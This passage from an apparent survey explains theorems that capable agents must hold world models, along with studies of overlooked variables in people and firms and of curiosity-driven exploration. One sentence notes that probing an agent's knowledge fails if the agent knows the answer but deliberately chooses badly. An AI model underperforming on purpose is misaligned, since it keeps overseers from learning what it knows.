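Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of data from a random policy, with ten agents for each amount of data. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone, using a simpler version of the either-or method.

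With questions of depth 50, the average error in the estimates was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Increasing the depth from 10 to 600 reduced the average error from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents with the most data, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents with the least.

This is roughly what we would expect if the method recovers each agent's own model, including its mistakes. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 random steps cover each combination about 100 times on average. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03. With 500 steps, each combination gets about five tries and the typical error is about 0.14, which better questions can't reduce because the agent never had the missing information.

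All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the method still worked well on average. The experiment is weaker evidence that competence produces a model, because the researchers used model-based agents, which were built to estimate transition probabilities and plan with them. A harder test would use agents trained only to achieve goals, with no explicit model.

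*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of competence at every goal with competence on average. Its error bound has one part that shrinks as the questions get deeper and another proportional to the agent's average shortfall. The second part doesn't shrink with depth because an agent with an excellent average score can still have a serious gap. An average shortfall of 4% might mean that the agent does slightly worse than it could everywhere, or that it does almost perfectly in most of the environment and terribly in one small area.

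### Randomised choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never randomises and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If the agent can randomise, the proof requires δ to be less than one half, because an agent that flipped a coin between the two alternatives would always succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The bound is also looser. With P = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and 24 attempts, the error can be as large as 0.14, compared with 0.065 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

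The result for hidden states holds even if every place in the warehouse looks the same to the robot, so that it never knows where it is or whether it has slipped. The either-or goals have no deadline, so the robot can wander at random until it happens to have driven at the ramp 20 times. It can achieve the goal without ever finding out that it did. Its only real decision is whether to honk or flash its lights at the start, and to get that right it has to know how likely slips are.

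Cifuentes explains that this works because the goals refer to the true states. If they referred only to what the robot observes, and every state looked the same to it, the robot could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. He adds that the result might also fail to hold if the robot were penalised for taking too long.

A robot that does well at goals about the shelves behind the locked mezzanine door must know something about them, but the theorem doesn't show how it could have learned it. If the robot has no source of information about the mezzanine, it won't be competent at those goals. If its operators set goals only for the part of the warehouse it can see, it can do well without knowing what is behind the door.

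Nayebi handles hidden states differently, by asking the agent to bet on what it will observe. Simple bets reveal little, because a robot that gives a lift a 60% chance of working and one that gives it a 90% chance will both bet that it works. But if an engineer lets the robot choose between betting on the lift and entering lotteries with known odds, the odds at which it switches reveal the probability it gives the lift of working.

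He also shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose the robot has seen staff bolt one of two shelves to the wall, and the shelves now look identical. The bolted shelf will hold a heavy pallet with probability 90% and the other with probability 10%. If the robot's memory state is the same for both shelves, it has to make the same bet on both. It will then be right half the time on average instead of 90% of the time, losing about 44% of the success it could have had. A robot that does better must have kept some record of which shelf staff bolted.

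The same reasoning applies to the shelves that loosen in humid weather. If the robot's past observations contain signs of humidity, a robot that predicts wobbles well enough must track a variable that stands in for humidity. But a robot without such a variable could keep predicting badly.

### What competence allows an agent to ignore

An agent needs a model of every transition to achieve goals about every transition, but it may need to model very little to achieve a single goal. Suppose the robot earns 8 points for getting a pallet upstairs, and the ramp brings it out at the north door or the south door with equal probability. A model in which the robot always comes out at the north door is false, but it gives the ramp the correct value of 8. A model can be as useful as an accurate one for a given set of plans if it gives those plans the same values. Christopher Grimm and colleagues named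 this idea value equivalence in 2020.

Such a model is reliable only while the goals stay the same. If the operators start awarding 10 points for deliveries to the south door and none for the north, the ramp is worth 5 points, but its value in the robot's old model is 0. As the range of goals grows, less can be left out of the model.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the world-model theorem for this situation. An agent's afforded actions are those that reliably have their intended effect in the current state. For example, reaching for a block is afforded when the block is beside the gripper, but not when it is across the room. The theorem says that an agent that is competent at deep goals using only its afforded actions must have an accurate model of those actions, but not necessarily of any others.

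A partial model can also make planning much easier. Suppose a task has only one solution, a sequence of four actions. An agent that chooses randomly among 20 actions at each step will need 160,000 tries on average to find it, while an agent that considers only five will need 625. But if the solution includes an action the agent ignores, it will never succeed. To avoid this, Khetarpal and colleagues give a small probability to the actions the agent would otherwise ignore, and adjust that probability to the task. For a four-action sequence, this takes at most about 30 times as many tries on average as the best fixed setting.

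The researchers tested partial models with a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together, using a language model to predict the results of actions. With three blocks, a planner that considered every action found no reward in its budget of four simulations. A planner that considered only afforded actions found a reward after 2.75 simulations on average and finished the task in five steps. The two planners made about the same number of calls to the language model. With five blocks, the partial model earned about twice as much reward as the full one. These are averages over only four runs. The researchers described the robot's basic abilities in the prompt, including rules such as "nothing may be on top of a block you move", so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would learn for itself what it can safely ignore.

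Still, it gives a capable agent a reason, apart from the effort of collecting data, to keep some gaps in its world model. Even an agent with a full model may plan better by leaving parts of it out. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats such omissions as a normal feature of world models, which only need to capture what is useful for prediction and decisions.

### What an agent must know about causes

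An agent that can predict the results of its own actions has some causal knowledge. If the warehouse robot is competent at goals that involve moving green tags and loading shelves, it must know that tagging a loose shelf doesn't make it safe. But it might not know why tags and bolts usually go together. Suppose staff always bolt and tag shelves overnight, between two of the robot's observations. The robot's transition probabilities will be the same whether staff tag shelves because they are bolted or bolt them because they are tagged.

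The difference matters if something interferes with the process. If the tag printer breaks down, staff will keep bolting shelves in the first case but not in the second. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, showed that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of interventions on its environment, such as this breakdown, must have learned an approximate causal model of it, and that an optimal agent must have learned an exact one. Comparing the two theorems, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same environment.

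Some causal questions remain open even for an agent that is optimal at every goal in Nayebi's test. Suppose the ramp and the lift each fail for half of all pallets. Would a pallet that failed on the ramp also have failed in the lift? The same pallets might fail on both, or the failures might be independent. The transition probabilities are one half in both cases, so the agent can choose actions perfectly without knowing the answer.

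### Whether a competent agent will seek out a better model

Richens and colleagues argue that their theorem rules out building a general agent that doesn't learn a world model. That seems right for agents that meet their standard, but whether capable agents will close the gaps in their world models by themselves is a separate question.

The theorem establishes what a competent agent must have learned, but not how it learned it. In the experiment, the researchers collected the data with a random policy, so the agents did not choose what they observed. An agent that explored its surroundings deliberately and one that got all its knowledge from engineers could both pass the same test. The closest Richens and colleagues come to a claim about exploration is their remark that when learning a good model in advance is infeasible, an agent will need to do some of its learning while it acts.

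The assumptions also exclude many of the gaps that matter most. The agent must be able to reach every state from every other, so there can be no traps. If a bad lift would destroy the robot, the robot can't make 20 attempts and count the failures. The environment must also have a fixed list of states and unchanging transition probabilities, so someone has already decided which variables matter. If the list leaves out humidity and humidity affects the shelves, the warehouse doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

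A sceptic might also say that the theorem is close to circular. An either-or goal about the number of slips in 20 attempts amounts to a question about P, so an agent that answers many such questions correctly must know P. A warehouse robot's usual goals are nothing like this. Richens and colleagues reply in part that their proof needs only a small set of goals, and that other sets would probably work too.

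Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between slipping on one attempt and not slipping on any of the next 21. If P, the chance of slipping on an attempt, is 0.1, an optimal robot prefers 21 attempts without a slip to one slip, but prefers one slip to 22 attempts without a slip. These two preferences alone show that P is between about 0.099 and 0.103. However, these goals are still designed to test what the agent knows. As Nayebi says, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

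The theorems are more useful in their contrapositive form. If an agent's model is wrong about a reasonably common transition, the agent must do badly at some goal. Developers who want to keep an agent ignorant of something therefore have to accept that it will be bad at certain tasks, and the wider the range of tasks they want it to do, the less they can keep from it.

Engineers might try to use either-or goals to check whether an agent has a particular gap in its world model. Enough good answers to rule out luck would be strong evidence that the agent has the relevant knowledge. Bad answers are harder to interpret, because the method assumes that the agent is trying to achieve the goals it receives. An agent that knew the answer but had some reason to choose badly would look the same as one that didn't know.

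## Gaps that people and firms fail to notice

An engineer who suspects a particular gap can design questions to expose it. An agent has a harder time finding its own gaps. The robot with no variable for humidity, for example, assigns no value to a hygrometer, even a free one.

This mistake can lead to large losses. Suppose a shelf in the warehouse's east bay holds a pallet on dry days but drops it on humid ones, and 40% of days are humid. The robot earns 100 points if the pallet stays up, nothing if it falls, and 40 for using the floor rack instead. It treats the falls as random and uses the shelf every day, for an average of 60. With a hygrometer, it could use the floor rack on humid days and average 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76, so the readings are worth 16 points a day. But the robot's model gives the pallet a 40% chance of falling whatever the hygrometer shows, so no reading would change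 its choice.

Even if the robot thought there was a 1% chance that humidity explained the falls, it would expect the readings to add at most 0.16 points a day, which might not justify the effort of taking and storing them.

### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

An agent's choices affect what it sees, so a wrong belief can lead it to collect only evidence that seems to fit. For example, an instructor might watch a student perform, praise or criticise the student, then watch a second performance. Suppose that her remarks make no difference, that scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 points, and that a student's first score doesn't help predict the second.

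If the instructor believes that praise makes students lazy, she may criticise everybody. She correctly predicts how students do after criticism but never sees how they do after praise. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, which Levine and Fudenberg (1993) defined for games with several players in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when they play this way. Like the robot that never tries the lift, the instructor lacks data, which she could get by praising a few students.

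Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe an instructor who does praise some students and still gets it wrong. Her model leaves out regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. She assumes that

second score = first score + effect of her remark + random noise

Suppose she starts by honestly praising performances above the average and criticising those below it. The performances she praises average 8 points and the performances that follow average 0, so she sees a fall of 8 points after praise. Likewise, she sees a rise of 8 points after criticism. She concludes that criticism is better than praise by 16 points.

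Now suppose that an unfair remark damages her reputation, and the damage is worth twice the distance between the first score and the average. Criticising a performance that is 5 points above average loses her 10 points, which looks worthwhile for a gain of 16. So she starts criticising performances that are slightly above average and saves her praise for the best. The biggest falls follow the best performances, so praise now looks even worse. She eventually settles on criticising every performance up to 8.8 points above average, which is 81% of them. Scores then fall by 14.3 points on average after praise and rise by 3.3 after criticism. Her mistake loses her about 2.6 points per student.

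Esponda and Pouzo call such a situation a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The agent's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the closest to the truth that its model allows. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over what the agent observes, of

ln(true probability of the observation / probability the model gives it)

In the long run, Bayesian updating concentrates an agent's beliefs on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, even if every hypothesis is wrong. The agent's beliefs guide its actions, which affect what it observes and therefore the divergence of each hypothesis. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of agents who learn this way converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

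The instructor in this equilibrium keeps praising 19% of performances, so she always has enough data about both remarks, and more data of the same kind only make her more confident.

### Farmers who overlooked the size of their plants

People sometimes don't look at data that would correct them, even though they already have it and their model could accommodate the truth. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) studied seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia. These farmers tie pieces of raw seaweed, called pods, to lines in shallow water and harvest them 35 to 40 days later. They had farmed seaweed for 18 years on average. Nearly all of the 489 farmers surveyed could say how far apart they set their lines, but 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess what size was best.

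Hanna and colleagues explain this with a model in which a farmer gives each feature of his crop some probability of mattering, and spends a little time and effort on each feature he tracks. If he thinks pod size is unlikely to matter, he doesn't track it. His pods then vary at random, so he runs an accidental experiment every season, but he can't learn from it because he doesn't know which pods were large. He can lose a great deal by ignoring a feature that would take very little effort to track, because he decides what to track from the loss he expects, which may be far smaller than the actual loss. In models of rational inattention, by contrast, agents know what is worth attending to, so their losses from inattention can't exceed the value of the time and effort they save.

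The researchers tested this with trials on 117 farmers' own plots. For 65 farmers, they sorted the pods each farmer had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and planted each size on separate lines. They estimated that the median farmer could raise his income by 7% by switching from his average size to the best of the three, and by 23% by switching from the worst to the best. For the other 52 farmers, they tried a set range of weights, and the estimated gain from moving to the best was 38%. These gains are projected from trial yields, not measured incomes. The trials with the second group also tested the distance between pods, which farmers did pay attention to. The best distance was 15 cm for 80% of them, and most were already using about that.

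The farmers saw or helped with the planting, weighing and recording, but when the researchers returned, pod sizes had not changed significantly compared with a control group. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of results from his plot with the best size highlighted. About two months later, pods in the trial group were about 7 grams heavier than the control group's trend would predict, compared with a starting average of about 106 grams.

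This last result is rather weak, because it is significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level when the analysis compares each farmer with himself. Pods in both groups had become smaller since the first survey, so the trial group had on average shrunk its pods by less rather than enlarged them. The evidence for a change between the two follow-up visits is stronger (p = 0.003 or 0.015, depending on the method). But the table came with a recommended size, and no group received a recommendation without the data, so some farmers may have followed the recommendation rather than the data. However, only about 10% had said beforehand that they would change their methods because an NGO or the government recommended it.

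The evidence that the farmers had overlooked pod size is much stronger than the evidence about what made them notice it.

### Commuters who had to try another route

On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, working paper 2015, journal article 2017) used travel-card records to track what commuters did afterwards. The sample was 18,113 people who took the Underground on every non-strike weekday morning over four weeks and travelled on at least one strike day.

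Some of these commuters had made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. Among them, those who changed their journey during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the rest to be making a different journey a week after it ended. In the full sample, journeys in the disrupted group also became about 1% shorter relative to the others, or roughly 20 seconds on a 32-minute trip. This average combines many people who returned to their old route with a few who found something better.

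One problem is that people who change their journey during a strike may also be the kind who change it in any other week. Comparing commuters by whether their usual station closed, which they couldn't choose, gives a difference of only 2.6 points. Larcom and colleagues think this figure is too low because closures of stations where people change trains, which don't appear in the records, also disrupted some of the comparison group.

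They also looked for signs that commuters had been missing information. The Underground map distorts distances more in some areas than in others, and the strike tended to affect commuters more if their usual stations were in badly distorted areas. Commuters on slower lines also seemed more likely to switch, although this result was less consistent.

### First impressions and learning traps

Psychologists and organisation theorists have studied simpler ways of getting stuck. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, proposed that the way people and organisations learn may make them seem to dislike risk and change, even if they have no built-in dislike of either. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

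Suppose an option pays 10 or −10 with equal probability, and people who have a bad first experience never try it again. Half the people who try it will go on believing that it pays −10, while the other half will continue and learn that it averages 0. The average belief will be −5, and half the population will choose a safe option worth −1 over this one, even though this one is better on average. As Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, people who overestimate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, but people who underestimate it stay away and don't.

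He also shows that people can underestimate the option without avoiding it completely. If they try it nine more times after a good start but only once more after a bad one, their estimates will average about 1 and −5 respectively, so the overall average is still too low at −2.

A trap can also come from generalising too broadly. Suppose opening a package loses a point if it is both blue and square, and gains a point otherwise. Somebody opens a blue square package, blames the colour, and avoids all blue packages from then on. Every red package they open is good, as they expected, so they never discover that round blue packages are good too. If the four types are equally common, they earn an average of 0.5 points per package, the same as if they opened everything. They could earn 0.75 by avoiding only the blue square packages.

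*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) documents this kind of trap, in which selective attention prevents people from finding the true rule. Attending to a few features normally makes a complicated environment easier to learn, but here it hides the feature that matters. People given feedback only on what they chose tended to use one of the two features, while those who saw the results of every option tended to use both. In a series of experiments, people kept falling into the trap even when the researchers made changes that should have helped. Rich and Gureckis conclude that organisations, animals and machines can fall into it too, although their direct evidence comes from people and computer simulations.

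### Whether these people were being rational

The farmers and commuters may have decided that learning more wasn't worth the effort or risk. Cutting seaweed to an exact size takes work, and a commuter who tries a new route might be late. On this view, their gaps are harmless, and any sensible agent would leave such gaps when information is hard to get.

Larcom and colleagues estimated that a saving of 40 seconds a day, which they assumed would last four years, was worth about £380. They based this value on a study of how commuting affects people's life satisfaction. A commuter with accurate expectations should therefore refuse to try the most promising new route for a single day only if the trial would cost more than that. Larcom and colleagues found such a high cost implausible.

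That figure is probably too high. It amounts to about £36 per hour saved, more than twice the average take-home pay they used. At roughly £14 an hour, the total would be nearer £145. This still seems a lot for one morning's inconvenience, but the calculation also assumes that one trial brings the average gain, and a commuter might have to try several routes to find a better one. In the published article, Larcom and colleagues draw the safer conclusion that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

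Hanna and colleagues point out that farmers who already considered their methods optimal would have had no reason to respond to the table. They also think the farmers could probably see the differences and do the calculations, since a typical farmer's pods varied by 39 grams, about a third of their average weight, and the farmers had found the right spacing.

Even if everybody were rational, the gaps in their knowledge could still be large. The farmer in Hanna and colleagues' model uses his attention as well as possible given what he believes. So "rational given their costs" can mean that the information wasn't worth having, or only that people believed it wasn't.

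### How overlooked gaps close

Variation closes a gap only if the agent records both what varied and what happened. The strike helped some commuters because it made them do something new, and they easily noticed how long the new journey took. Forced variation helped the farmers much less, even though their pods had varied in size for years. By harvest time a farmer can no longer see how big a pod was when he planted it, so he would have to remember its size for five weeks to connect it with the yield.

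An agent can also check whether its predictions fail in ways they wouldn't if its model were correct. The instructor's model implies that students with higher first scores will have higher second scores. If she plotted one against the other, she would find no relationship. Her model also implies that her errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, but their standard deviation after criticism is 12.6. She won't find either problem through Bayesian updating, which only compares the hypotheses in her model with one another, so she has to test the model as a whole.

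The right check isn't always obvious. The robot's model of the east-bay shelf predicts that 40% of pallets will fall, and 40% do. But it also predicts falls on both of two consecutive days 16% of the time. If 80% of humid days are followed by another humid day, the real figure is 32%. The robot can infer from this mismatch that its model is missing something, but not that it is missing humidity. In a self-confirming equilibrium, no check of this kind will find anything, because every prediction the agent gets to test is correct.

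Hanna and colleagues instead suggest looking for overlooked variables by asking people what they do. In their model, people persistently get a feature wrong only if they don't track it, so a feature is worth checking if people answer "I don't know" when asked about it. Inconsistent practice is another clue. Pod size, for example, varied about twice as much across farmers as the distance between lines did, with each measured relative to its average.

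Outsiders can point out what an agent has missed. Hanna and colleagues discuss an experiment in which consultants gave free advice to a randomly chosen group of Indian textile plants. Much of the advice concerned things the managers could have seen for themselves, such as rubbish on the factory floor. Productivity rose by 17%. In another study, teachers watched videos of their own lessons while an expert commented, and the following year their students improved by the equivalent of moving from the 50th to the 59th percentile. The consultants and experts may also have passed on new information, so neither study isolates the effect of noticing.

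Advice works only if people trust it. Doctors dismissed hand-washing long after somebody suggested that it could prevent deaths, and only the germ theory of disease persuaded them.

Errors can survive competition because a wrong model is sometimes more profitable than an accurate one. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, at a price of 120 minus their total output. If both understand this, each produces 40 units and earns 1,600. Now suppose firm A believes that extra output lowers the price only half as much as it really does. Firm A produces 60 units, its rival earns the most by cutting back to 30, and the price falls to 30. Firm A then earns 1,800 and its rival 900. Firm A does not notice its error because its formula for the price, 75 minus half of total output, correctly gives 30 as long as both firms keep producing these amounts.

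If both firms make this mistake, each earns 1,152, but a firm that corrected its model would earn only 900. The error can therefore spread through an industry and persist, leaving every firm worse off. It raises a firm's profit only because the rival reacts; a monopolist with the same belief would earn 3,200 instead of 3,600. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020) and *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) study this kind of competition, in which a model's survival depends on the payoffs it brings, not on its accuracy.

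### From people to other agents

How much of this applies to non-human agents depends on the mechanism. The hot stove effect and Berk–Nash equilibria don't depend on boredom, forgetfulness or any other human weakness. The first can arise in any learner that samples less of what has gone badly, and the second in any learner whose model excludes the truth.

In Hanna and colleagues' model, the seaweed farmers overlook some features because paying attention takes effort. A farmer who could track everything without effort would learn the best setting for every feature. A software agent that logs all its actions comes closer to this than a person can, and it would at least have a record of its pod sizes.

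But it still has to decide which relationships in the log to examine. With 1,000 recorded variables there are 499,500 pairs, and even if none of them were related, a test at the 1% level would flag about 5,000. An agent needs some prior idea of which pairs to take seriously, and that idea can be wrong in the same way as the farmers' was. The agent is more likely to miss something important when a task has more features. Suppose each feature has a 20% chance of mattering, and the agent wrongly dismisses a fifth of those that do. The chance that it has dismissed at least one important feature is 34% with 10 features and 87% with 50.

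An agent with many copies can divide up the search if the copies don't all start with the same idea of what is worth checking. The seaweed farmers could learn from many neighbours, but most of those neighbours didn't know the size of their own pods either.

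## Experiments with artificial curiosity and active learning

A seaweed farmer who tested pod sizes could choose which to plant, and choosing well might save him several seasons. Computer scientists have measured how much a learner gains from active learning, in which it chooses its own data. They have also built agents that receive intrinsic reward for learning, or for something close to it.

### Choosing which data to collect

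Suppose the warehouse robot's scanner can read labels up to some distance between 0 and 1 metre, and the robot wants to find that distance to within 1 millimetre. If it tests 1,000 distances at random, the longest that works and the shortest that fails will be about 2 millimetres apart on average, so the midpoint will usually be close enough. If it chooses its tests, it can start at 50 centimetres, try 25 or 75 next depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests narrow the range to 1/1,024 of a metre. To get within ε of the answer, random testing needs on the order of 1/ε tests, while this binary search needs about log₂(1/ε). A thousand times more precision therefore takes about 1,000 times as many random tests, but only about ten more tests with binary search.

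*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) gives examples where choosing the tests hardly helps. Suppose the scanner works at every distance except in a dead zone 1 millimetre wide, which could be in any of 1,000 places. A successful reading now rules out one place instead of half of them, so the robot needs about 500 tests for an even chance of finding the dead zone, whatever its strategy. If the dead zone is 20 centimetres wide, the robot will hit it after about five random tests and can then find its edges with two binary searches of about ten tests each.

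So an agent that chooses experiments very well can still take a long time to find a small, isolated gap in its world model. It does much better with clues about where to look. If one label in 10,000 had a mark showing whether the dead zone was nearer or farther away, the robot could return to binary search, though it might have to check thousands of labels to find a marked one. Dasgupta describes a geometric version of this trade-off.

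Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman later showed that active learning does help in many of these hard cases when the required accuracy is high enough, often reducing the number of tests exponentially. The robot has to find the narrow dead zone only once. It can then locate each edge to within a millionth of a millimetre with about 20 more tests, while random testing would need about a billion.

Noise also reduces the saving, but how much depends on the kind of noise. If the scanner gives a wrong result 10% of the time at random, the robot can repeat each test seven times and use the majority result. This takes 70 tests instead of 10 and gives the robot about a 97% chance of getting all ten steps right. The errors may also follow a pattern that makes even the best rule the learner can express wrong in some cases. For this situation, *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*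 (Hanneke, 2025) proved that the main term in the number of labels needed is always smaller for active learning, by a factor proportional to the best rule's error rate. If that rate is 10%, the saving might be roughly tenfold, and it no longer grows as the required precision increases.

The gains from active learning can be modest in practice. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, studied problems with few labelled examples and found that active learning improved on random sampling by 1–4%. Methods that made new examples by altering the labelled ones, or that also learned from unlabelled examples, brought improvements of up to 60%. Adding active learning to these methods still helped a little.

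An active learner can also waste effort on cases where the answer is nearly random, because it remains unsure about them. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls this "noise-seeking" behaviour and avoids it by letting the learner decline to classify such cases. Curious agents have the same problem more severely.

### Rewards for curiosity

In the scanner example, somebody has already decided what the robot should find out. An agent exploring a whole environment has to decide this for itself, and designers often guide it with a combined reward:

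total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The number β sets how much curiosity counts.

The simplest intrinsic reward is prediction error, the squared difference between what the agent predicts it will observe next and what it observes. Suppose the robot's error in a new aisle starts at 1 and halves with each visit, so the first four visits give rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A faulty lamp nearby is on or off at random with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 every time. From the fourth visit on, the lamp gives more reward than the aisle, so the robot will watch the lamp forever.

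A reward for prediction error does not distinguish uncertainty that more data would reduce from randomness that no data can reduce. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an imagined agent that cannot stop watching static on a television.

In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress instead, measured as the fall in prediction error. The robot then gets rewards of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 from the aisle as its predictions improve, and nothing from the lamp. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) presents a recent version for agents that see images, called Learning Progress Monitoring. One neural network predicts the next observation. A second predicts how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The agent's reward is this predicted old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale. The second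 network provides an average, because a comparison with one noisy sample of the old error can come out negative even when the agent has learned something.

However, an agent can fail to make progress either because there is nothing to learn or because its model can't express what there is to learn. The robot with no variable for humidity will never get better at predicting which days the east-bay shelves wobble. If it seeks learning progress, it will stop observing those shelves, just as it would a faulty lamp. Seeking learning progress therefore keeps the robot from getting stuck on the noisy TV, but also steers it away from some of the gaps in its world model.

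Information gain measures the change in the agent's beliefs directly. Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, give a formula for the gain an agent should expect from an action. The agent imagines each possible result, works out how its estimates would change, and averages the changes:

predicted information gain = Σ P(result) × D(updated estimate, current estimate)

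D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here measured in bits. Suppose the robot initially considers every probability of the lamp being on equally likely. Its predicted gain from the first look is 0.082 bits. After it has seen the lamp on five times and off five times, the gain from another look is 0.004 bits, and after fifty of each it is 0.00007. The lamp is as unpredictable as ever, but the robot now knows nearly everything there is to know about it, which is that it behaves like a fair coin. (Inq's exploration fades for the same reason.)

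Exact information gain is hard to compute for an agent with a large neural network, so some designers use disagreement among several models instead. They train the models on the same data from different random starting points and reward the agent for going where the predictions differ. The models usually disagree about places the agent has rarely visited. With enough data they agree even about the lamp, because they all predict 0.5. But they can also agree when they are all wrong. If none of them can represent humidity, they can agree on wrong predictions about the shelves, and the agent will get no reward for exploring there.

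### How well curious agents learn

Little and Sommer tested predicted information gain in three kinds of simulated world, with 200 examples of each. "Dense Worlds" had 10 states and 4 actions with random effects. "Mazes" had 36 rooms and 30 transporters that all led to the same place. "1-2-3 Worlds" had 10 states and 3 actions, which led to one, two or three possible states. The agents had no task, and the researchers scored each one by how far its estimates were from the true transition probabilities.

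In Dense Worlds, an agent that acted at random learned almost as fast as an ideal agent that could jump to any state. In Mazes, the random agent learned much more slowly. So did an agent that always took the action with the highest immediate information gain, because the informative rooms were often several moves away. An agent that planned ten steps ahead did far better.

The researchers also interrupted the agents at various points and tested how useful their models would be for reaching a chosen state or collecting as much reward as possible in 100 steps. Only the agent that planned for information gain was always among the best at both. It also did better than a reward-driven learner that had practised travelling to randomly chosen destinations, even at reaching a destination. A good general model therefore helped with tasks that the agent had never practised. But the agents' priors matched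 the process that generated the worlds, so the true world was always among the possibilities they considered. Little and Sommer say that exploration with false priors needs further work.

*Plan2Explore* (Rybkin, Hafner and Pathak, 2020) applied a similar idea to agents that learn from images. Its agent simulates possible actions in its learned world model and chooses those expected to lead to the most disagreement among an ensemble of models. The agent explored simulated robot bodies for 1 million steps without a task and learned to jump, run and flip. When it was then given tasks, it could work out how to do most of them from its world model without further practice. After some practice, it performed about as well as an agent that had received task rewards throughout.

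Hou and colleagues tested what happens when the environment contains a source of noise. In one experiment, the agent controlled a car in a valley, and the researchers counted how many of 100 combinations of position and speed it reached. In the noisy version, it could take an extra action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers.

| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
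|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error for features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The learning-progress agent was the most robust to noise, but it explored less than the others when there was none. The difference between learning progress and disagreement in the noisy version is small for an average of only five runs, especially since the learning-progress scores varied a lot. The collapse in the last row is much clearer, even though that method uses features chosen partly to filter out irrelevant noise.

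Hou and colleagues also used learning progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game where rewards are very rare. The intrinsic reward faded as the agent became familiar with the rooms it had found, then jumped after about 20 million steps when it entered a new area. Intrinsic reward can therefore recover after it fades, but only after the agent comes across something new.

### Curiosity in dangerous places

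Information gain avoids the noisy TV in theory, but Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, found that it can still cause problems. They built a grid with ordinary floor, slippery ice that moved the agent unpredictably, and lava that killed it. They compared agents that sought novelty, information gain or empowerment, which is how much an agent's choice of action affects what happens next. Empowerment is high when each action reliably has a different result.

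The first agent was tabular, meaning it kept a separate count for every transition it had seen. Over 10,000 steps, the version that sought information gain discovered the most states, but it kept returning to the ice to learn how it moved there and often died by sliding into the lava. The version that sought empowerment never left its starting position. A version that added the two rewards explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death.

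In these experiments, death only ended an episode, and the agent could start again. In a real trap, with no restart, the most curious agent would have learned nothing after its first mistake. Its reward also did not penalize dying, whereas an agent whose goal was to use what it learned would have had a reason to avoid the lava.

The second agent used Dreamer, a system that learns a compact description of the world from images. When the agent sought information gain in a harmless world with randomly moving walls, it fixated on the walls and rarely visited the goal. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that, in practice, information gain often fails to distinguish reducible uncertainty from randomness.

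This is probably due in part to how they measured it. The Dreamer agent's reward was the difference between what its model expected to happen and what it believed after seeing the result. By that measure, the faulty lamp provides a full bit of information at every look, since the robot goes from 50% to certainty about whether the lamp is on. The robot learns the lamp's current state every time, but nothing more about how the lamp works. The reward will fade when the agent has nothing left to learn only if it measures learning about how things work.

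Mantiuk and colleagues then moved the Dreamer agents to new layouts and rewarded them only for the task. Agents that had sought novelty or information gain did well in predictable environments, and those that had sought empowerment did better in unpredictable ones. Combining information gain with empowerment was generally at least as good as either alone.

### Designing experiments and adding hypotheses

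Bayesian experimental design uses information gain to choose scientific experiments. The expected gain about which model is right equals the uncertainty about the result minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the experimenter knew the right model. This gain is high when the models make confident predictions that conflict. Suppose two equally likely models both give an experiment a 50% chance of success. The result is as uncertain as possible, but observing it would not help identify the right model, so the expected gain is zero. If one model instead gives success a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, the expected gain is 0.53 bits.

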